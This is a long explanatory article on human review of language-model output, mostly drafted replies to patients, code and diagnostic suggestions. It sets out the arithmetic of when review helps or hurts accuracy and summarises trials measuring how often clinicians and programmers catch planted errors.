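# Human-in-the-loop review of LLM outputs and the risks of making people reviewers only

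## What does it mean to make a person the reviewer of a language model's output?

In human-in-the-loop review, a person checks an automated system's output before it takes effect. In recent years the system has often been a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text. An LLM composes an answer by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Hospitals use LLMs to draft messages to patients, and software firms use them to write code. LLMs make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to have a person read the output before anyone uses it.

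"Human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person takes part in a system's operation, including ones where the person does most of the work. Critics mainly object to the narrower reviewer-only role, in which the model produces the work and the person only accepts, edits or rejects it.

LLM output is hard to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that older AI systems mostly gave their overseers a single item to judge, such as a risk score, whereas an LLM can produce a long text or a body of code, often with no single correct answer to compare it with. Errors are also hard to spot because a model states invented facts ("hallucinations") in the same assured prose as true ones. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) notes that people easily spot nonsense on subjects they know but overlook it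 elsewhere, so reviewers are best protected against these errors when they already know the answer. *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical consultations into written notes, adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the clinician has to notice something that isn't there.

### One reply, four ways to divide the work

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and someone has to answer the messages. Patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to a study reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Suppose a patient who has just had cataract surgery asks when they can wash their hair.

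Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery under three arrangements. In one, the surgeons wrote each answer from scratch, which took 52 seconds on average and produced about 90 characters, roughly one sentence. They rated this the most demanding of the three, and one surgeon kept thinking, "Am I forgetting something?"

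Alternatively, the doctor can write "two weeks" first, and the model then raises an objection or a point the doctor left out. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) identified 17 roles that models had across 113 papers on LLM-supported decisions. Several fit this arrangement, including "second opinion", "alternative perspectives" and "counterargument". The counterargument role often requires the person to record a decision first. The second-opinion role appeared in only four of the papers.

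In the reviewer-only version, the model drafts and the doctor reviews. When the surgeons in India could edit the model's draft by hand, the average time fell to 28 seconds, and they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). When they had to type instructions to the model instead of editing the text themselves, they took 46 seconds and revised 35.4%. Health systems now work this way at scale. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, reports that a drafting tool has helped its staff write more than 55,000 messages. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending.

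Finally, the model can act while a person monitors. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* describes a chatbot from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, that answers patients' health questions inside the patient portal. Staff might read a sample of these conversations, or only those that trigger an alert, but the patient will already have seen the answers.

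*Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes nearly the same spectrum for judging whether search results are relevant. Its four stages are human judgment; "model in the loop", where the person still makes the decision; "human in the loop", where the person reviews a decision the model has made; and full automation.

### What the author had and the reviewer lacks

*Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes clinicians as moving "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". (The brief gives its authors' views, not the agency's official position.) In principle the reviewer keeps full control because they can change every word, but they no longer do the work that comes before the writing.

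Part of that work is framing, or deciding what kind of reply the message calls for. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM drafts with clinicians' replies to primary care messages. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Three small open models with no special guidance did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. Those drafts went straight to a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians, and to a treatment plan 82% of the time, compared with 19%. Adding a short description of the kinds of content clinicians include to the prompt raised symptom questions to 26%. A doctor reviewing a finished-looking assessment still has to notice when the reply should have been a question.

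A doctor who writes the reply also has to gather information, by looking things up and thinking about who is asking. One surgeon in the study by Sharma and colleagues explained that a rural patient swims in a borewell and a city patient in a pool, so advice on swimming depends on which one wrote in. A generic draft doesn't prompt the doctor to consider this. The AHRQ brief adds that people remember information better when they have generated it than when they have only read it, so a reviewer may also come away knowing less about the patient. Software is also taking over some of the information gathering. Vanderbilt Health has begun to roll out an assistant that asks patients follow-up questions and drafts their message to the clinic, though patients can decline the questions or send their original wording. If the clinic also uses drafted replies, a model may have worked on both the patient's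 message and the reply before the doctor reads either.

The third loss is the hardest for a reviewer to notice. Most messages have many defensible replies, and the reviewer sees only the one in the draft. In the surgeons' study, the draft reply to the hair-washing question advised waiting one week. One surgeon would have said two, and left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". He had his own figure in mind, but a less experienced reviewer would have seen no sign that anyone recommends a different wait. Such disagreement is ordinary in medicine. Seegmiller and colleagues calculated that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save only 24% of the editing, about the same as the best commercial model they tested (26%).

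### Where the phrase comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm when the automation goes wrong. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises a grave action before it happens. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an example at a Brookings event of when this is difficult, in which a plane is on its way to bomb South Korea and there is no time to have a human in the loop (*"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, Axios, 2025). In machine learning, people label data or rate a model's answers, and developers use the results to train the model further.

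These meanings now overlap. A doctor who approves a drafted reply with one click is catching mistakes and authorising a message, and may also be supplying training data. The jobs require different things. Someone who must step in when things go wrong needs the skill to do the task unaided, someone who authorises needs time and the power to refuse, and a rater needs little more than an opinion.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what can go wrong when a computer runs a process plant or flight deck and a person watches. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Operators who only monitor lose the skills they would need to take over. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective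 watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer is there because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen, only whether they look "acceptable" overall. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Automation leaves the operator with a job that only somebody actively controlling the process could do. Her points about unused skills and uncheckable decisions carry over more easily to a doctor with an inbox than her point about attention, since the doctor reads a new text every minute.

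### Terms

Research on review has a small vocabulary of its own, and the cataract patient will do for most of the examples.

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of checking for oneself, even when it is wrong. A draft tells the patient to fast for six hours before surgery, and the doctor sends it without stopping to recall that two hours is enough under local anaesthetic.
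- *Anchoring* is the pull that an answer seen first exerts on a person's own later judgement. A doctor who would have said two weeks reads "one week" and settles on ten days.
- *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong output, whatever the reason. The six-hour draft going out unchanged is a case of it.
- *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct output. A doctor deletes a sound draft because yesterday's was bad.
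- *Augmentation* means that the person with the model does better than the person alone. A doctor gets 80 replies in 100 right unaided and 85 with drafts.
- *Synergy* means that the person with the model does better than either the person alone or the model alone. If the model by itself gets 90 right, the doctor's 85 is augmentation without synergy, and 93 would be synergy.

The last two can differ. In the example with 85, the doctor has good reason to be pleased with the tool, but the patients would have been better off with the unreviewed drafts. Clinicians who trust a tool too much save the most time but are the least likely to catch its mistakes, according to the AHRQ brief. Those who trust it too little may check everything and gain nothing.

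### The argument against the reviewer-only role

Critics tend to present their case as a single complaint, but it contains five claims that need different kinds of evidence.

1. On decision-making, the claim is that people decide worse, or at least more narrowly, when they start from an answer and not from the problem. Biro and Salvador warn of "functional fixedness": a plausible diagnosis from a model makes clinicians less likely to consider rarer ones. Dan Taylor-Watt, in the newsletter post *AI in the loop*, objects to the picture itself, in which AI does most of the thinking and the person's part is to brief it and check for mistakes.
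2. On reliability, the claim is that reviewers miss many of the errors they are there to catch. Biro and Salvador's reason is complacency, which grows as errors become rarer. Mitchell and colleagues add that AI systems err in patterns that a check of the output alone does not detect.
3. On transparency, the reviewer sees a product and not how it came about. Bainbridge made this point about control rooms: an operator who disagrees with the computer needs to be able to trace its decisions back to the place where they part ways. For Mitchell and colleagues, a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop".
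4. The systemic claim concerns effects that no single review would reveal. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight degrades the overseer, and that the damage can feed back into the models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count approvals as success, then training favours output that is easy to wave through.
5. The ethical claim is about blame. Mitchell and colleagues say that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have virtually none of the mechanisms they would need to do it well. Bainbridge had already called the monitor's job "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep up the abilities that the responsibility requires.

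Someone could accept some of these and reject others. Experiments can settle much of the first two. The fifth is partly a moral question, and it would remain even if reviewers caught most errors, because someone would still be responsible for the rest.

### The case for review

People can defend review while accepting that reviewers make mistakes. Biro and Salvador say that, at its best, review combines the efficiency of AI with human judgement and knowledge of context.

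A hospital can also add a review step without redesigning anybody's job, and reviewing can save time. Reviewing took the surgeons in India about half as long as writing, although nearly all of the saving came from drafts they didn't edit. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. Savings in live use are smaller. Memorial Hermann reports saving nine seconds per comment on a test result, and TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study that found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, with the warning that reviewing and editing might cancel the gain.

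Review also keeps a person accountable for the output. Sharma and colleagues point out that licensed practitioners, not software, are responsible for medical advice. According to the American Medical Association's *Never terse, always on*, a member of the care team at Ochsner Health must review each drafted message before it goes out, and a footer tells patients that part of the text was auto-generated and that their clinician edited and approved it. The EU's AI Act similarly requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system for writing scientific papers in which models can recommend changes, but only the human author decides whether the science is valid, the method is adequate, the evidence suffices, and the paper should be released. If a second LLM does the checking instead, which is the obvious cheaper substitute, the work can look reviewed even though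 no independent person is accountable for it.

Reviewers do catch errors. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition, although a misheard word is probably easier to spot than a plausible invention. In the surgeons' study, a surgeon corrected a draft telling patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated the reviewed drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers their colleagues had written from scratch. But the study did not test unreviewed drafts, so it cannot show how much of that advantage came from the review and how much was already in the drafts.

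## Does adding a human reviewer make the result more accurate?

Whether the review itself improves accuracy depends on how often the model is right, how often the reviewer corrects wrong outputs, and how often the reviewer makes right outputs wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *a* be the model's accuracy. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer turns into right ones, and *f* the false override rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. Accuracy after review is then

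*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part is the share of outputs that were right and stay right after review, and the second is the share that were wrong and that the reviewer corrects. Subtracting *a*, the accuracy without review, gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. Review therefore helps only when the share of outputs the reviewer corrects, (1 − *a*)*c*, is greater than the share the reviewer makes wrong, *af*.

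Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 draft replies to patients through a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong drafts (*c* = 0.5) and spoils one right draft in 20 (*f* = 0.05). If the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy rises to 90.5%. If the hospital then switches to a model that is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 10 of the 20 wrong drafts and spoils 49 of the 980 right ones. Review now lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.1%, though that is still higher than the 90.5% the hospital got with the old model.

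With the 90% model, this reviewer could spoil up to 5.6% of the right drafts before doing net harm (0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9). With the 98% model, the limit is 1.0% (0.02 × 0.5 ÷ 0.98), and even for a reviewer who caught every error it would be only about 2%. The reviewer's catch rate has to be more than 9 times their false override rate when the model is 90% right, and more than 49 times when it is 98% right. Being more suspicious of every draft won't achieve that, because it raises both rates. As the model improves, the reviewer has to be more selective, changing very little and nearly always being right to do so.

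Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve and errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If the reviewer of the 98% accurate model caught 30% of errors instead of 50%, the share of correct outputs they could wrongly override before review reduced accuracy would fall from 1.0% to 0.6%.

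A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, so they waste time but can't make the output less accurate. Reviewers can lower accuracy only by intervening, as people did in an experiment on heart-sound recordings with a system that was right 90% of the time.

### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To put different tests on one scale, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

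On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection compared different tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

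Since *a* was 0.73 in both tasks, the whole difference must come from *c* and *f*. For birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90%, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. For hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which seems plausible.

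The effect of combining people with AI also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. Performance fell when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It rose when they produced open-ended content (g = 0.19), but that gain was based on 34 results and could have been chance.

This evidence is mostly about earlier AI, so it is a limited guide for anyone planning LLM review. The AI in these experiments was usually a classifier that offered a label rather than prose, and about 85% of the results came from decision tasks. The results also varied widely, and the researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble real jobs. The baseline is hard to beat because it is the score of whichever did better in each experiment, the person or the AI, including any luck. The loss was also not stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee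 AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they kept only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

In 2024 the same researchers named open-ended creation with generative AI as a promising place to look for synergy. Their *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the October 2026 run of a self-updating meta-analysis, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. The run covers 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, all on generative AI. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

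That second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, since gains were larger in smaller experiments. Both figures combine measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality. The checks on the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers for each stage. Still, two largely separate bodies of research now support the same conclusion. In the newer one, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that is a correlation across studies and may reflect other differences between them.

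### Trials with doctors

The best evidence on LLMs comes from medicine. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt that the researchers had refined, scored 92%. That score comes from three runs through the same six cases, and the estimated 16-point lead over the physicians without GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

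The trial did not identify why the physicians had gained so little. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of this research for surgeons, therefore cautions against blaming overconfidence. It also describes a trial with a better outcome, in which 92 physicians planned treatment for written cases. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

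Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused Goh and colleagues' cases with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and comment on where the two differed. One group saw the model's analysis first and scored 85%. The other group wrote down their own answers first and scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw the model's analysis. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from either group's score with the model.

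So a better workflow closed most of the gap but showed no sign of synergy. The three-point difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about ten points. The group that saw the model's analysis first did significantly better on final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. In the other group, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the clinicians saw the model's analysis.

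However, the second opinion was less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly separate list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. A person's answer can anchor the model's, so when the model agrees with a clinician, it may only be repeating the clinician's own diagnoses.

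In a trial in kidney medicine, doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5 were less accurate than GPT-5 alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to name up to three possible diagnoses for difficult cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

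The doctors in the AI group recorded an answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor corrected the answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were right at the start, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. Seeing the suggestions therefore improved the doctors' first answers with almost no loss. But compared with simply accepting GPT-5's suggestions, the 93 cases are false overrides, far too many for the doctors to offset in other cases.

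The largest of these studies used a newer model and found much the same. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a medical safety test from 100 cases, based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In 2026 they added a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chatbot, and two with any resource they liked. AI help raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored below many of the models alone. GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate step that the physician then left out of the plan. The physicians and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes, so adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either those plans or the recommendations it gave them.

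Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible clinical studies up to June 2025 but could pool only two for overall diagnosis and treatment scores. In those two, clinicians working with a model scored an average of 4.88 points higher than clinicians alone. The predicted range for a new study's result was −32 to +41 points, so the average is close to useless as a forecast for any particular hospital.

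These results don't apply directly to the reviewer-only role, because in most of the trials the doctor wrote the answer and the model advised. A doctor who did nothing kept their own answer, while a reviewer who does nothing keeps the model's. The eye surgeons left about three-quarters of their drafts unchanged. Reviewers of drafts therefore probably override right answers less often than the kidney doctors did, but they probably also let more wrong answers through. The trials with doctors don't measure which effect is larger, and as the arithmetic shows, that will depend on the model's accuracy.

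### When the pair beats both

In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than students alone or the LLM alone. According to the paper, experiments have rarely demonstrated this kind of synergy.

The strongest evidence against these discouraging averages comes from a larger, non-medical study. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People gained an estimated 16 points even from working with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was right only 39% of the time alone. They also improved on questions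 that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o corrected a wrong answer on 29% of questions and introduced an error on 8.6%.

They then ran the same analysis on an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received AI advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. People and the AI together did worse than people alone on every item that the AI got wrong. The gains came almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right, and people captured only 21% to 38% of what they could have gained by always picking the better of the two answers.

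Reviewing a finished draft seems closer to receiving one-way advice than to having a conversation, so this result counts against the reviewer-only role. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the difference in results. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study could talk to GPT-5.4 as much as they liked. When they used it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

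A person and a model together can be more accurate than either alone only if the person knows something the model doesn't. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gives an extreme example of what happens otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 of 40 rare cases right. Before seeing any AI output, most physicians in both the senior and mid-level groups got the other four wrong too, so a majority of either group could not have corrected the model on any case. Seeing the model's answers helped the physicians with the cases that only the model had gotten right, which fell from 13 to 4. The cases that both the model and most physicians got wrong fell only from four to three.

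Sending people only the questions on which the model has low confidence does not necessarily avoid this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this approach on 122 such questions, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. People who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more often than not.

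The same applies when the reviewer is another model. Wu and colleagues had LLMs check each other's medical plans, and this helped only when a strong model did the final review. Pairing models from different companies scored 2.6 points higher on average than having a model review itself, presumably because their mistakes overlap less.

### Better than the person, or better than the model?

In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, kidney doctors scored 57.5% with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it, which is a strong reason for a hospital to give its kidney doctors the tool. A regulator deciding whether a doctor must have the last word on every GPT-5 diagnosis should instead compare the doctors using GPT-5 with GPT-5 alone, which scored 77.1%. On that comparison, the doctor's involvement appears to lower accuracy. Quoting only one of these comparisons can mislead readers, either by making human involvement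 look like a proven safeguard or by making a useful tool look like a failure.

The best-known success of 2026 compared doctors working with and without AI, so it can show only whether AI helps doctors, not whether a doctor's review makes the AI's output more accurate. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine, assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Heart specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which were assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases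 and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

That is good evidence for giving general cardiologists such a tool, at least at a centre like Stanford, which supplied the cardiologists, patients and judges. But O'Sullivan and colleagues did not have AMIE's own assessments scored alongside the others, so we don't know whether the cardiologists improved them, left them as they were, or made them worse.

The cardiologists seem to have caught some of AMIE's errors. They reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases, and when they challenged AMIE about an invented finding, AMIE usually withdrew it. This is weaker evidence that oversight works than O'Sullivan and colleagues take it to be, because the 6.5% includes only hallucinations that a cardiologist noticed. Someone would have to check AMIE's output independently to learn how many they missed.

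If a person is going to do the checking anyway, reviewers using AI should be compared with reviewers working without it, not with the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Courts are a likely example. When a defendant in a debt case never responds, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check that the creditor's paperwork supports the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant improved reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time on each requirement by more than 25%.

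A model's lead on written cases also doesn't show that it would do better unsupervised in a clinic. The kidney cases were curated descriptions built around a single diagnosis, while real records are scattered and noisy. Bentegeac and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about replacing doctors. They cite a review of 4,609 clinical LLM studies in which LLMs beat the human comparison group in only 33% of head-to-head tests, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies probably used models that are weak by today's standards, but the effect of realism is harder to dismiss, so the value of *a* from a test may be too high for the ward.

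The alternative to a model's advice may also be no advice at all. Wu and colleagues found that taking no action had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their 100 cases. Following a model's advice exactly had that potential in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Where patients wait months for a specialist, a review step that adds to the queue delays care further, and accuracy scores don't measure the harm from that delay.

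### What an accuracy score leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. Wu and colleagues instead had panels of doctors rate how much harm each mistake could do, and gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. The reviewer of the 98% model repaired 10 drafts and spoiled 49. If the 10 errors would have caused severe harm and the 49 caused only mild harm, review removed 240 points of harm and added 49, so patients were much safer even though accuracy fell by almost four percentage points. If the severities were reversed, review would have removed 10 points of harm and added 1,176.

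So a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having if they are good at catching the errors that matter. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, which doesn't prove that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

More than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' test were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, and a reviewer reading a finished plan is likely to miss these. The true share may be lower, because the automated grader often counted steps as missing when the plan implied them without stating them.

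Results can also improve on one measure while problems remain on another. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians using LLMs wrote better documentation, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

Finally, accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a review is worth doing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, starts from a break-even error rate, below which skipping review is acceptable. That rate depends on how serious an error would be. To show that a model is below it, someone has to check a number of outputs equal to about 3 divided by the rate, all from the same kind of task, and find no errors. In one of the paper's examples, the break-even rate was 4.5%, which requires about 67 error-free outputs, so 140 error-free briefs were more than enough to justify skipping review. If errors were serious enough to lower the break-even rate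 to 0.1%, about 3,000 would be needed.

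## How many of the model's errors do reviewers catch?

A hospital's log of reviewers' corrections contains only the errors that somebody noticed, as does the cardiologists' count of AMIE's hallucinations. To measure a catch rate, researchers usually put mistakes into a model's output, give it to people to work with, and count the mistakes that remain. In most of these experiments, people missed more errors than they caught.

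### Planted errors in messages and code

The experiment closest to everyday review of drafts, by Biro and colleagues, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four replies contained a serious error. One misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

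In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four that contained errors. On average, they caught about one third of the flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed any given error, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

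Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed reply unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the reply but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked the substance.

The study was small, with twenty physicians and four errors. It also had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so some of the physicians who missed the blood clot might also have missed it when writing from scratch.

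*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar catch rate among 36 people with at least basic Python skills who supervised a coding agent, a model that writes and edits code by itself. Each person completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an error that made an automatic test fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent error, meaning that it passed the test but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%.

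In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory test, but often the extra check could not have revealed the error. For example, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the code was meant to add up a member's charges, and the planted error made it ignore refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this error, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Participants produced evidence of the error in 35 cases, but in five of them they didn't see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

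For 79% of the silent errors they missed, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded gaze, heart rate and typing. Gaze and heart rate did not reliably separate good reviews from bad ones, but typing did. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the error, and 43% on tasks where they missed it, presumably because careful reviewers stop to read and think. A manager who treats activity in logs as a sign of diligence could easily reward the less careful reviewers.

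### Bad advice and trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of them got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

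Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases.

These averages understate the effect of a bad suggestion, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, bad suggestions lowered scores by about 23 points on each. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss was therefore probably larger among those who read the bad suggestions.

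The trial cannot show that bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice, because no group worked without the model. The gap of nearly 12 points combines the harm from flawed suggestions with the help from sound ones. A doctor who would have scored 73% unaided lost only the help of sound suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial also had no untrained group. The course may have made the doctors much harder to mislead, or it may have done nothing. The trial shows only that the course didn't make them immune. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals on 72 physicians with AI training.

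Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

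In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be people's ordinary tendency to defer to advice when they are unsure.

### A system that slowly stops working

A model can also make errors in many cases in a row, for instance after a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. The reviewer then has to notice that the system has changed.

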